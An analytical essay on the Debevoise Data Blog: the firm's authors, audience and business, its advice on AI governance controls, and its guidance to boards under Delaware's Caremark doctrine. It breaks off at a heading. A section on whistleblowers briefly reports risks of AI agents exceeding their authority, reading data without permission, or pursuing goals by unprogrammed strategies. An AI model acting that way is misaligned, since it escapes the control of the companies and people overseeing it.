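# The Debevoise Data Blog on corporate AI governance and regulation

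## Who writes the blog, who reads it and what the firm gains

The Debevoise Data Blog is a free public blog on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, privacy and data law. Debevoise & Plimpton, an international law firm with its main office in New York, publishes it, and the firm's lawyers write it. They write mostly for companies that use AI, such as insurers and asset managers, and much less for the laboratories that build it. Much of the blog covers AI governance, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and records by which an organisation decides where and how AI may be used. For example, a company is doing AI governance when it lets staff use a chatbot for some tasks, forbids it for others and records who approved what.

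Many companies learn what a new AI law requires from a lawyer's summary rather than the statute, so a blog like this one is useful for seeing what large companies hear about AI risk. Readers have reason to ask how far to trust it, because the people who describe the risk earn their living by helping companies deal with it.

### The firm and its authors

The blog belongs to Debevoise's Data Strategy & Security group, which covers AI, cybersecurity, privacy, business continuity, data governance and the vetting of companies before mergers. Legal 500, a directory of law firms, lists Luke Dembosky and Avi Gesser as the group's co-chairs. Gesser also heads the group's AI practice.

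Gesser joined the firm in January 2020, according to BTI Consulting's short profile *Avi Gesser*. NYU School of Law's *PCCE Welcomes Four New Members to its Board of Advisors* lists him as counsel to the chief of the Justice Department's criminal fraud section from 2010 to 2012. The firm says its extensive writing on AI governance began in early 2020, so the blog's AI coverage is about as old as his time there.

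Chambers, which ranks lawyers, calls Gesser "a primary author" of the blog. Teams write most of the posts. A 2025 post on a new cyber and emerging technologies unit at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has nine authors in NYU's republished version. Charu Chandrasekhar, Erez Liebermann, Matt Kelly, Johanna Skrzypczyk and Anna Gressel are among Gesser's frequent co-authors.

The posts cover subjects such as the legal risks of software that analyses customers' voices on the phone and Colorado's rules for insurers that use AI. One two-part series is about a US Treasury report on AI and cybersecurity in finance. Cybersecurity comes up often, as in the May 2025 post *Lessons for AI Risk Management from Ten Years of Cybersecurity Implementation* (Chandrasekhar and Gesser, 2025). So does financial regulation, as might be expected from a firm that presents its AI practice as one for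 financial services and insurance clients.

On an older, undated page, Debevoise counted over 80 "articles and webcasts" on AI governance and compliance on the Data Blog. The page lists a podcast episode about ChatGPT, so it dates from November 2022, when the chatbot was released, or later. The Chambers profile credits Gesser with co-authoring over 215 articles on AI legal issues. That figure covers his articles wherever they appeared and leaves out those his colleagues wrote without him, so the two figures can't be compared to measure the blog's growth.

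### What a post looks like

A typical Data Blog post is a client alert, a short free publication in which a law firm reports a legal development, explains what it means for companies, and ends with steps they should consider. Large law firms publish many of these, all in much the same form.

A post on ChatGPT at work follows this pattern. It begins with the development, a change in habits rather than law, as people who had first used the chatbot for recipes, poems and workout routines started using it for their jobs. It then describes how employees use ChatGPT and the risks that follow, and ends with policies that, in the version NYU republished, "companies should consider implementing to reduce those risks."

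Lawyers who write for the public often advise readers to "consider" a step. They do not know the reader's business and have not agreed to act for the reader, so they offer options and leave the decision open. This is sensible professional practice, but it makes the advice hard to prove wrong. For example, if a post recommends that companies consider a written policy, and nothing bad happens to companies without one, that does not show the recommendation was mistaken.

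Some posts start from the firm's own experience rather than an outside event. In a post on why AI projects disappoint, which NYU republished, Gesser, Kelly and six co-authors write that over three years they watched companies in many sectors adopt AI, and that a few abandoned the effort because they had not dealt properly with risks such as cybersecurity, privacy, contracts and data quality. These observations are valuable because few outsiders see so many companies at once. But the clients are anonymous and the opening doesn't give the number of projects, so nobody outside the firm can tell how many companies "a few" means, or whether they gave up because of poor risk management.

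The same lawyers also write longer memoranda and pieces under the label "Debevoise Update". These are separate publications, though they circulate alongside the blog and resemble it in tone.

### Who reads it

The blog's main audience is in-house counsel, the lawyers a company employs directly, followed by compliance officers, corporate secretaries and directors. The evidence for this is where else the firm's writing appears.

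One such place is the blog of New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement, which has republished many Data Blog posts. NYU School of Law's *PCCE Board of Advisors* lists the general counsel of Pfizer, Merck and Barclays and the chief compliance officers of MetLife and KKR, the kind of people the firm would like to reach. It also lists Gesser and another Debevoise partner, Winston Paes. The board does not oversee the programme's activities, so there is no reason to think that Gesser places his own posts, but republication by a body he advises is weaker evidence of independent interest than republication by one with no ties to him. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a blog with a similar readership, has also carried the firm's work.

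Two discussions of the firm's work come from organisations with no such tie on record. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dunshee, 2022), an April 2022 post on the subscription site TheCorporateCounsel.net, recommended a five-page Debevoise memorandum on AI to readers who advise boards. Four years later, Randi Morrison of the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, summarised another Debevoise board memorandum for the association's members in *Director AI Expertise Considerations & Alternatives* and added a consideration that the firm had left out.

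The firm's practice pages give totals for clients and articles but none for subscribers or visits. We can tell from the reposts and notices whom the firm addresses and who passes its writing on, but not how many people read a given post, let alone how many companies changed anything after reading it.

### What the firm sells

The posts are free to read. Some carry a notice that they may count as attorney advertising, the term in American professional rules for communications lawyers use to seek clients. The notice is a legal precaution, but it is also accurate, because a general counsel who has read a clear post on a new rule knows which firm to call for help with it.

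First, the caller can buy ordinary legal advice. On its 2026 practice page, Debevoise lists help with regulators' examinations, AI licensing contracts, vendor risk, bias in insurance underwriting, and the oversight duties of boards. The firm also says there that the practice "has advised over 240 clients" on AI issues, drew on five years of advising "over 100 clients" to build its software platform, and is counsel to "approximately 150 clients". The wording suggests that these totals cover different periods or kinds of work, but the firm does not explain how they relate. On the older page, it reported over 60 current AI clients, so the practice has probably grown a good deal, though its exact size is unclear.

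The second product is that platform, the Suite of Tools for Assessing AI Risk, or STAAR. Law360's *Debevoise Builds Tool To Help In-House Attys Assess AI Risk* described the original as a subscription service for in-house counsel. Subscribers get model policies, training materials, trackers of new regulation, and descriptions of common AI uses, with the risks of each and ways to reduce them. They can also see how the firm's other clients and subscribers are handling the same problem. According to Debevoise, the system answers questions only from material the firm has vetted, and users can trace each answer to its source.

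The firm launched version 2.0 of the platform in March 2026, using portal software from the legal technology company Legora. Law360's *Debevoise To Upgrade Its AI Adoption Tool For Clients* reported in October 2026 that another version is due in 2027. The blog and the platform cover many of the same subjects. The general account of a risk is free on the blog, but the policy template, the list of controls and the comparison with other companies require a subscription to the platform.

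### Whether such writing overstates the danger

If fear of legal trouble brings in work, lawyers may exaggerate the trouble. Using a blog to attract clients is not improper, though, and plenty of good technical writing exists because somebody hoped to sell something.

The best-known test of that worry comes from employment law. Under the usual American rule, an employer may dismiss a worker for almost any reason. By the 1980s, courts in several states had accepted an exception called the implied contract theory, which let a worker sue if the employer's handbook or conduct amounted to a promise to dismiss only for good cause. In *Professional Construction of Law*, Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992) surveyed published court cases in six states and compared the threat these suits posed to employers with the threat described in personnel and law journals. They found "a striking disparity" between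 the two.

*Organizationally Sensible vs. Legal-Centric Approaches to Employment Decisions With Legal Implications* (Roehling and Wright, 2003) reports that workers won 78 percent of the implied contract cases described in the human resources journals. They won 15 percent of the actual cases from California and Michigan, two states whose courts were thought very receptive to such claims.

That is a big gap, but it needs careful reading because the 78 percent comes from personnel journals, not from law firms' publications. A journal has good reason to report the surprising case in which a worker wins, so its articles could describe every case correctly and still leave readers with a badly inflated idea of a worker's odds. Published cases are an imperfect measure too, because many disputes settle and never produce a judgment.

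The professionals may also have been right. In *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights, and Why Does It Matter?*, Estlund (2002) accepts that personnel professionals have an interest in inflating employers' fear, but concedes in a footnote that costly precautions may be preventing far greater costs. Nobody can settle this by looking only at companies that took the precautions. Similarly, a company that follows advice on AI governance and is never sued does not learn whether it needed the advice.

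Defenders of the lawyers usually reply that concern for their reputation keeps them honest. A firm like Debevoise depends on repeat clients. Its readers include lawyers who can check the rules themselves, and rival firms publish alerts on the same developments within days. A firm that raised false alarms would lose credibility with the people it wants to impress.

I find this only partly persuasive because of a theoretical article, *Skewing the Results* (Langevoort and Rasmussen, 1997), which has no data of its own. Langevoort and Rasmussen agree that clients, rivals and in-house lawyers limit exaggeration. But they argue that a client notices advice that was too lax much more easily than advice that was too cautious. The client sees the mistake when a court strikes down a deal the lawyer approved, but when the lawyer demands needless precautions and nothing goes wrong, the lawyer appears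 to have done well.

In their example, a client is 90 percent confident that its lawyer is accurate, and believes that a deal has a 50 percent chance of trouble if the lawyer's advice is bad. The lawyer thinks the true risk is 30 percent. If she says so and trouble comes, the client's confidence drops to 84 percent by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If she says 40 percent instead, it drops only to 88. Exaggerating makes little difference when all goes well, since confidence then rises to 92 percent instead of 93. In this model, a lawyer's reputation therefore benefits from moderately overstating risk.

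It is unclear how far the 1992 study and the 1997 article apply to the Data Blog, since neither examined it and both are older than the law it covers. Unlike private advice, a blog post can be checked by anyone. That should make the blog's writers more careful about the text of a rule, where a mistake would be embarrassing and easy to spot. It does much less to make them careful about predicting whether a regulator will act, because readers have little to check those predictions against.

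Langevoort and Rasmussen also expect lawyers to tell clients "You can do it, but you'll need my help" rather than simply say no, since a client who drops a project needs no further help with it. So the posts of 2025 and 2026 in which Gesser and his colleagues urge companies to adopt AI do not refute the suspicion of bias. If the blog errs towards caution, its authors are more likely to recommend an unnecessary review or policy than to oppose a project.

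## Advice on managing AI risk inside a company

Debevoise has advised companies on internal controls for AI since ChatGPT reached offices, in blog posts, memoranda and a guide chapter. If the blog recommends needless reviews and policies, they are most likely to appear in this advice. The recommended controls have stayed much the same, but the firm has become much more supportive of companies using AI.

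### The posts of 2023

In *The Value of Having AI Governance*, Gesser, Brundage and colleagues wrote that some companies banned chatbots in 2023 because they had no way to separate good uses from bad ones. The lawyers recommended a pilot programme in which a few employees try out possible uses and report to a committee drawn from several departments. The committee then decides which uses to forbid, which to allow and on what conditions. Companies that already had such a committee generally coped better with ChatGPT, they wrote, because setting one up takes time and some false starts.

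The blog's other reasons for having an AI governance programme concerned outsiders more than the technology. Regulators were demanding AI governance without explaining what it required, so a company with a working programme might influence what examiners expected. The company could also use the programme to rebut a claim that it had adopted a tool carelessly.

Debevoise's *The Top Eight AI Adoption Failures and How to Avoid Them* (2023) covers disappointing AI projects, intellectual property, business continuity, disclosure and fairness, and suggests ways to reduce each of the eight risks it describes. For example, many models trained on historical prices failed during the pandemic because markets had changed, so the firm suggests testing models against unlikely events and alerting their operators when inputs shift. A résumé screener that penalises a one-year gap in employment may reject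 many older women who took time off to raise children. To reduce this risk, the firm suggests checking whether an input stands in for sex or race, and testing or removing any input whose predictive power nobody can explain.

The firm describes the rejected applicants as a source of "regulatory and reputational risk". A company's lawyer would naturally see them that way, but harms that nobody is likely to sue over get less attention as a result.

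### The controls, step by step

Suppose a bank wants a tool that drafts credit memos, in which an analyst describes a borrower and recommends whether to lend. If the bank followed the combined advice in the firm's texts, it would take seven steps.

The process would start with intake, a written inventory entry for the proposed tool. Gesser and colleagues suggest recording the tool's purpose, inputs, outputs and training data, the person responsible for it, and who may be harmed, among other details. Asking about harm is useful because it makes a bank's lending team, for example, think about borrowers as well as the bank.

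The next step is to rate the tool's risk. The committee cannot study every tool, so the same lawyers recommend sorting tools into low and high risk and sending the riskiest to the committee first. A tool rated low-risk may get little further attention. But the post leaves each company to choose its own risk factors, and the firm keeps its detailed risk lists for STAAR subscribers. The bank should probably rate its tool high-risk, because the firm names lending among the decisions that anti-discrimination law may restrict.

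The bank would then run a pilot. In 2023, Debevoise recommended running some high-risk tools for a period in a sandbox (a test environment separate from live business) or alongside a proven method. The bank's analysts would keep writing their own memos for a while and compare them with the tool's.

Debevoise's *Why Businesses Are Accelerating AI Adoption and Eight Hallmarks of Success* (September 2025) warned that AI tools had improved so much that people were relying on them too heavily in pilots, because "it is hard to find mistakes with a low error rate." It advised quality controls that run throughout the pilot and can catch infrequent errors. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a tool makes a serious mistake in one memo out of 100, and the mistakes are independent. A pilot of 100 memos would have a 37 percent chance of containing none. The pilot would need about 300 memos for a 95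 percent chance of containing at least one, and a reviewer would still have to spot it.

Before the tool reads real files, the bank has to check its vendor and its own right to use the data. In 2023 the firm suggested examining a vendor's security, or giving it only synthetic or anonymised data, and having it delete confidential data as soon as practicable. By 2026 data rights had become the larger worry. In *New York Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Chambers guide chapter, the firm's lawyers call them "the real bottleneck" for many organisations. A large organisation may have hundreds or thousands of non-standard contracts, some of which predate generative AI and may still restrict its use. For example, a non-disclosure agreement might let the bank use a borrower's accounts only to assess one loan, which could rule out using them to improve the tool. The lawyers want someone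 to read these contracts before the project starts.

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and Shankman (2026) write in *AI Is Making Everyone a Potential Competitor* that a customer or supplier can now use shared data to build a competing product, and they link that possibility to companies' data contracts. In an earlier post, which NYU republished, the same three lawyers named contractual limits on data as the biggest AI challenge companies would face in 2026.

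The fifth step is human review, which Gesser and Shaji (2025) discuss in their May post, *AI Risk Management Part 1*. The firm argues in the Chambers chapter that a short policy telling employees to check outputs is no longer enough, and that a company should decide how much review each use needs. The bank might have a second analyst compare every figure in a memo with the borrower's accounts, but require much less review when the tool summarises a training session.

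Then the bank has to decide which records to keep, such as prompts, outputs and approvals, and for how long. Here the chapter draws on the 2026 oversight report of FINRA, the body that supervises American brokerage firms. According to Debevoise, FINRA emphasises testing before and after deployment, monitoring prompts and outputs, tracking model versions, using human validation and retaining logs. FINRA treats AI agents, systems that act with some independence, as a separate risk and urges brokerages to adopt supervisory procedures specific to them. Debevoise thinks the lesson applies beyond brokerages.

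The last part of the advice covers escalation, the rules for who hears about a problem and who can stop the tool. Gesser and colleagues recommended that companies plan how to respond to an allegation of bias or another defect, and rehearse the plan. This advice resembles cybersecurity practice, the subject of a May 2025 post by Chandrasekhar and Gesser. In a Bloomberg Law column, Dembosky and Gesser expect that when a model behaves unexpectedly, companies will ask their lawyers whether to shut it down, how much to investigate and whether to tell regulators. They call the lessons of cybersecurity "a good place to start" on those decisions.

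### When staff should label AI work

Many companies require employees to check AI output but let them pass it on without mentioning AI. *Why Companies Should Consider Requiring Internal Disclosure of AI Use* (Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, February 2026) suggests a labelling rule and includes a sample policy provision. In *Internal Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*, Morrison (2026) told members of the Society for Corporate Governance about the sample provision.

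The Chambers chapter says a company may ask staff to identify which parts of a document AI produced if AI generated a material portion of it, someone will rely on it to make a decision, and a mistake or omission could affect that decision.

Suppose a bank analyst uses AI to draft the section of a credit memo on a borrower's existing debts, and the bank's credit committee will read the memo before voting on a $20 million loan. The draft leaves out a clause in an older loan that forbids the borrower to take on more debt. The memo meets all three conditions, so the analyst should label the section. An email moving Tuesday's meeting to Thursday needs no label, even if AI wrote all of it, because nobody will base an important decision on it. The email would need a label if it also told the committee that the borrower had no other restrictions on its debts.

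The firm argues that a reviewer may sensibly defer to a trusted colleague who spent hours on a document, but should be slower to defer when AI may have invented an exception or dropped a limitation. Labels also help managers see where AI is useful and whom to credit or blame for an idea. This reasoning is sound, and the rule takes little effort to follow. Its weakness is that it relies on the person preparing a document to apply the label, often without knowing how a reader will later use the document. Employees who fear looking lazy also have a reason to leave the label off, although the firm hopes that routine disclosure will remove the embarrassment.

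### From caution to urging adoption

In 2023 Debevoise thought a temporary ban on generative AI could be wise, but its later writing is much more critical of bans. The memorandum *One of the Biggest AI Risks Is Not Letting Employees Use AI* (July 2025) compares AI bans with earlier bans on text messages at financial firms. Those firms often forbade business texting without offering an approved alternative, so employees used WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal, where their employers could not supervise or easily retrieve the messages. Between 2021 and early 2025, investigations by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, led to more than $3 billion in penalties. Debevoise expects that a ban on AI note-taking in meetings would similarly lead employees to record on their own phones. It advises companies to approve one tool, begin with low-risk meetings and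 set rules on consent, accuracy and retention.

Two months later the Data Blog presented delay itself as a risk. Debevoise's reasons for faster adoption included better and cheaper tools and "a retreat in comprehensive AI regulation." The firm wrote that caution had been prudent for many companies in 2023 and 2024, but that too much of it now created "a significant risk of being left behind." The full title of *AI Advantages Tend to Compound* (Amirfar, Bannigan and colleagues, January 2026) includes the risk of "falling too far behind." The May 2026 guide chapter repeats both the warning about bans and the claim that early success with AI leads to more.

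The argument about bans is the stronger of the two. The firm was already making it in 2023, so it did not invent the argument to suit a more enthusiastic market, and the texting cases show that employees will break a rule that makes their work harder. The comparison with texting fits best for companies such as brokers and asset managers, which regulators expect to supervise their staff's communications and hand them over. A furniture maker that bans chatbots may also lose control of confidential data, but it is unlikely to face penalties like those in the texting cases.

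The claim about falling behind has less support, because it rests mainly on what the firm has seen among its clients. It is also a judgement about business, in which lawyers have no special authority. The retreat in regulation is a weak reason to move quickly, since it reduces the legal consequences of a bad decision without making the tool less likely to cause one. In the same post, the firm also reported that errors were becoming harder to catch.

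### Whether the controls reduce harm

A company could follow every step above and produce little more than paperwork. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman argued that this was happening in privacy law, with trainings, audits and paper trails replacing real protection of people's data. He drew on the work of Lauren Edelman, who co-wrote the 1992 study of dismissal suits and described how organisations adopt visible signs of compliance that courts and regulators then accept as actual compliance.

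The firm's advice is open to the same criticism, because a company can get good at demonstrating accountability without making fewer mistakes. The firm recommends that companies keep records partly so that they can answer accusations, and in the Chambers chapter it tells them to consider how they will "demonstrate that human accountability remained meaningful."

Human review is the control to examine most closely because so many others rely on it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which AI predictions could either replace a person's judgement or assist it. People put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated the accuracy of their own information. A reviewer can therefore check too little when the AI seems sure and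 overrule it when it is right. A bank analyst faces consequences that online fact-checkers do not, and so might take more care. But a credit memo is much longer than a single claim, and its prose may sound equally sure throughout.

Working conditions can make human review worse. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2026), on AI in legal work, describes lawyers who bill in six-minute units and have no time to verify everything, and a reviewer who sees a tidy paragraph and an "Approve" button but not the sources the system ignored. BCG recounts a similar problem in lending, where the EU's Court of Justice found in December 2023 that credit decisions ostensibly made by people were in effect automated, because those people routinely relied on an algorithm's score alone.

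Companies still have good reason to keep records. In a lawsuit brought by the American Council of Learned Societies, plaintiffs alleged that the US government had unconstitutionally ended more than 1,400 federal grants because they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to Sidley (2026), a law firm, government staff had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", requesting a yes or no and a brief explanation in under 120 characters. Sidley describes the process as lacking sufficient human involvement, oversight and validation. Keeping the prompt didn't save any grants, but it let the court see how little staff had asked of the tool. Records can also limit damage. If the bank logs which version of its tool drafted each memo, it can find and recheck every memo from a version later found faulty.

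On this evidence, the controls most likely to reduce harm change what the tool can do or what happens to its output, such as withholding sensitive data, running the old method in parallel, or giving someone the power to switch the tool off. Requiring a reviewer's approval does much less unless the reviewer has the time and information to refuse. In its guide chapter, the firm asks for "meaningful human review" but doesn't propose a way to measure it. A bank could measure this by planting known errors in some draft memos and counting how many its reviewers find.

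### Frontier models and whistleblowers

The advice so far concerns ordinary office tools. The blog also discusses frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as a threat to the client's own security. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in critical software. Within three weeks the Data Blog published a post on the subject, *Mythos*, by Chandrasekhar, Dembosky and colleagues (2026).

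In the Chambers chapter, the firm explains that Mythos matters even to companies that will never use it, because such models shorten the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack that exploits it. They also help defenders. The firm expects boards and senior managers to face more questions about whether they understand the change, whether their vendors use AI in security-sensitive work, and whether their incident plans cover AI-enabled fraud. The firm does not discuss whether Anthropic should have built the model or who should decide on its release.

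The firm also correctly predicted that Mythos would sharpen what New York's regulators expect. The forecast was fairly safe, since the state's Department of Financial Services had already written to companies about AI and cybersecurity in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) reports that the department issued two letters on heightened cyber threats on 21 May 2026, the date of the chapter's last update, one of them specifically about frontier models. According to Greenberg Traurig, the steps in the guidance include managing software flaws on shorter timelines and adding tests and human oversight before AI-written code goes live. Ropes & Gray's *What You Need to Know — and Do — Now* recounts that in July the European Central Bank told important eurozone lenders to produce action plans on AI-driven cyber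 risk by the end of October.

The firm's clients may also face complaints about AI behaviour from their own staff. The firm first wrote about such complaints in Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2024) and returned to them in a memorandum of the same title (2026). The memorandum lists dangers that AI safety researchers would recognise, such as AI agents exceeding their authority, accessing data without permission, or pursuing a goal by a strategy that their developers did not program and cannot easily follow. But the firm's concern is how a company should respond when an employee complains about such things.

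Speed matters because the Department of Justice rewards early reporting. Under a programme announced in 2024, a company that reports its own misconduct promptly, and within 120 days of an internal complaint, can earn a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it, provided it meets the programme's other conditions. A whistleblower can earn a share of the money the government recovers, but only for information the government does not already have, so both the company and the whistleblower have a reason to report first. Prosecutors also now ask how a company uses AI, whether it has assessed the risks, and what controls test and constrain its systems, so the company's AI inventory and logs become evidence.

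Debevoise advises companies to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, protect the complainant's anonymity and include people who understand AI in the investigation. It also advises them to check that they can support their public claims about AI and that their confidentiality agreements don't stop anyone from reporting concerns to the SEC. This advice could do good, because an engineer who reports that an AI agent has been reading files it shouldn't would get a competent hearing.

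The firm is less convincing on the size of whistleblower risks. It writes that they "have sharply increased since 2024", citing the spread of AI agents and polls, including one in which only 5 percent of Americans said they trust AI "a lot", but it gives no count of AI complaints. It also acknowledges that the SEC under its current leadership has brought only one AI-related fraud case, and that its whistleblower awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. This looks like the moderate overstatement that Langevoort and Rasmussen's model predicts, though the firm fairly points out that the time limit for bringing securities fraud cases will outlast the present administration.

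The firm advises companies to reply promptly to employees' complaints, partly so that frustrated employees do not take them outside the company. Stephen Kohn and Sophie Luskin argue in a 2025 post published by NYU that the law should make outside disclosure easier. They support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from May 2025 that would give AI industry employees clear channels for lawful disclosures about safety and protect them from retaliation.

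## Advice to boards of directors

Boards of directors supervise the managers who run a company's controls, and Debevoise has been advising boards on AI since at least April 2022. Much of that advice rests on a legal doctrine from Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, about when directors are personally liable for failing to supervise.

### What the law asks of directors

Section 141 of the Delaware Code puts a company's business under the direction of its board. Directors must inform themselves and act with reasonable diligence (the duty of care) and act honestly in the company's interest (the duty of loyalty). A Caremark claim, named after a 1996 case, is a lawsuit alleging that directors breached their duty of loyalty by failing in bad faith to set up or heed a system for overseeing serious company risks.

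Shareholders can argue that the directors never tried to set up a reporting system. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell, shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, set aside no meeting time for food safety and had no process requiring managers to report on it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed.

The alternative is to argue that the directors had a reporting system and consciously ignored its warnings. Boeing's shareholders tried this after January 2024, when a panel called a door plug flew off a 737 at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Their complaint devoted 95 pages to reports to the board that they considered red flags. Judge Morgan Zurn dismissed it in August 2026 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Under her ruling, a red flag has to reach the directors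 and signal lawbreaking or serious harm so clearly that they must know they need to act. It also has to concern the kind of misconduct that later caused the damage. Even a grossly negligent response is not enough, because the directors must know they are neglecting their duty.

The opinion shows how lenient this standard is. Some Boeing workers had been certifying production steps incorrectly, and directors learned from a 2023 report that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement." Zurn still saw no red flag, because managers were investigating the causes and retraining staff.

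Procedural rules make these claims even harder to pursue. The claims belong to the company, so shareholders must normally ask the board to bring them. To skip that step, the Boeing shareholders had to allege specific facts showing that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

Some claims survive a motion to dismiss. Bonadurer, in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, describes a September 2025 ruling that let most of a case about drug regulation proceed. But plaintiffs whose claims survive are still far from winning. The Blue Bell case went to trial and finished in March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described a result favourable to the directors as "highly probable."

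### Applying the doctrine to AI

Debevoise made the connection to AI in an April 2022 memorandum, *AI Oversight Is Becoming a Board Issue* (Gesser, Regner and colleagues). It argued that directors could face Caremark claims at companies where AI had become a "mission-critical regulatory compliance risk", while acknowledging that such claims are extremely hard to win. It suggested that boards at those companies consider seven steps:

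- Put AI on the agenda periodically, and decide whether the full board or a committee oversees it.
- Learn which AI systems matter most, what data they use and what could go wrong.
- Ask how much the company spends on AI, and how much of that goes to compliance and reducing risk.
- Make one manager or management committee responsible for AI risk.
- Check that managers have working policies, risk assessments and ways of reporting to the board.
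- Get briefings on serious AI incidents and on whether the response worked.
- Record all of this in the minutes.

Regner, Gesser and colleagues (2023) repeated the list, with small changes, in *Board Responsibility for AI Risk Oversight*, an article for the magazine Directors and Boards. They added that Delaware's Court of Chancery had so far dismissed Caremark claims over cybersecurity incidents, which are probably the closest precedent for AI.

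The list follows *Marchand* closely. The Blue Bell board allegedly had no committee, no agenda time and no regular reports, and a board that took the seven steps would have all three. The advice is sound as legal protection. The Boeing ruling supports it, because the judge refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence against the directors who received it.

The firm's main example fits the doctrine less well. Both texts cite Zillow, the property company that closed its house-buying business in 2021, partly because its algorithm priced homes badly. That was mostly a business risk. Delaware judges distinguish business risks, which they leave to directors' judgement, from the risk of breaking the law. Zurn quotes a 2022 decision saying that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. A board that never asked about a pricing algorithm might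 therefore face little risk of liability under Caremark, even if its shareholders lost a great deal of money. The risk would be greater if the board ignored clear evidence of illegal discrimination by a lending algorithm.

In May 2026, WilmerHale lawyers Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim over AI risk. Lawyers at Akerman said much the same a month later in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. In November, Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reported a shareholder suit in a California federal court alleging that the board of Google's parent company ignored signs that Google was misleading the public and training AI unlawfully on creative works and voiceprints. The plaintiffs have sensibly built their case on alleged lawbreaking rather than bad business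 decisions.

The 2022 memorandum also predicted that regulators would demand board oversight of AI, and this prediction was more accurate. By August 2023 the association of American state insurance regulators had drafted a rule requiring an insurer's board, or one of its committees, to adopt the company's AI programme.

### One owner for each important project

The Data Blog returned to the subject with Debevoise's *AI and Board Oversight* (June 2025), a short update prompted by the growing number of AI projects in clients' core operations. It suggests that boards ask managers to brief them regularly on major AI projects in the core business, make one senior executive or committee answerable to the board for the risks of those projects, and compare the projects with similar ones at other companies in the industry.

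The idea of a single owner comes from cybersecurity. Some companies give their chief information security officer, the executive in charge of protecting systems and data, a "dotted reporting line" to the board's audit committee. The officer still has an ordinary boss but can also report directly to the committee, which is useful when the boss does not want the board to hear about a problem.

Suppose a home insurer builds a tool to decide claims using photographs and repair estimates. It pays simple claims, rejects those it classifies as outside the policy, and sends the rest to a human adjuster. Debevoise would count this as a core project because it affects customers on a large scale and could affect legal compliance.

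The insurer must then choose an owner. The head of claims knows the work best but may be under pressure to cut costs, which the tool does partly by rejecting claims. The chief risk officer has less reason to play down a problem and would probably be the better owner, with a secondary reporting line to the audit committee. The update leaves the choice to the company and doesn't discuss this conflict of interest.

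Suppose the tool decides 200,000 claims a year, and a software change makes it misclassify burst pipes, which the policy covers, as slow leaks, which it does not. If that affects 1 percent of claims, it will wrongly reject claims from 2,000 households a year. The board first hears that complaints have risen and nobody knows why. Under the Boeing ruling, that report alone would probably not be a red flag. Then the state insurance regulator writes that the rejections break the law on handling claims. Directors who read the letter and knowingly let the tool keep rejecting claims this way would be exposed to a Caremark claim. If they had managers suspend automatic rejections and recheck the old ones, and recorded this in the minutes, they would probably be safe even if the fix went badly.

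The owner may struggle to explain a failure because, as Bongiorno and colleagues point out, AI systems often work as "black boxes", which makes them harder to monitor and diagnose. Boeing's investigators, by contrast, could point to four missing bolts. The insurer's board would need figures that reveal a problem before anyone understands its cause, such as the rejection rate before and after each software change and the share of rejections reversed on appeal. Debevoise asks for briefings but doesn't say which figures they should contain.

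Comparison with peers is the weakest of the three suggestions. The firm asks managers to explain other companies' controls "if knowable", but often those controls won't be knowable because insurers have little reason to publish how they supervise a claims tool. Matching the rest of the industry also proves little if every insurer has left out the same check.

### Lessons from the internet

In a December 2025 post, *Board and C-Suite Lessons for Getting AI Right*, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues compare AI with the internet 25 years earlier. They say AI is in its "Dial-Up" era, clumsy but worth adopting. They credit "Sergio", described as a "Virtual AI Specialist" at the firm, as a contributor.

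The post sorts companies into extenders, transformers and creators. An extender uses AI to do its existing business better, as newspapers did when they put articles online. A transformer changes its core business, as Netflix did when it moved from mailing DVDs to streaming. A creator builds a new business, as Amazon did with cloud computing. Chandrasekhar and colleagues want boards to decide which kind of company they are running, to expect some projects to fail, to pay for sustained training and to keep revising the plan. To their credit as outside advisers, they also warn that consultants cannot choose a company's strategy or its appetite for risk.

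Comparing AI to the internet works well for planning because both technologies can affect every department, keep changing after a company adopts them, and create unfamiliar legal risks. A board that remembers how often internet strategies changed between 2000 and 2010 is less likely to approve one large AI project and assume that no further decisions are needed.

It works less well as an argument for speed. The post cites Amazon and names companies that suffered from moving slowly, such as Sears, but it names none that were ruined by moving too early, as Pets.com and many others were in the dot-com crash of 2000. Leaving out those failures makes early adoption look safer than it was.

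AI and the internet also fail differently. A dropped dial-up connection was obvious, whereas Debevoise had warned three months before the post that AI's mistakes were becoming hard to find. An insurer that put its claim forms online in 2000 still had people decide the claims. The post accepts that AI "will not unfold exactly as the Internet did", but it doesn't discuss what changes for a board when the technology makes the decisions.

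### Whether a board needs an AI expert

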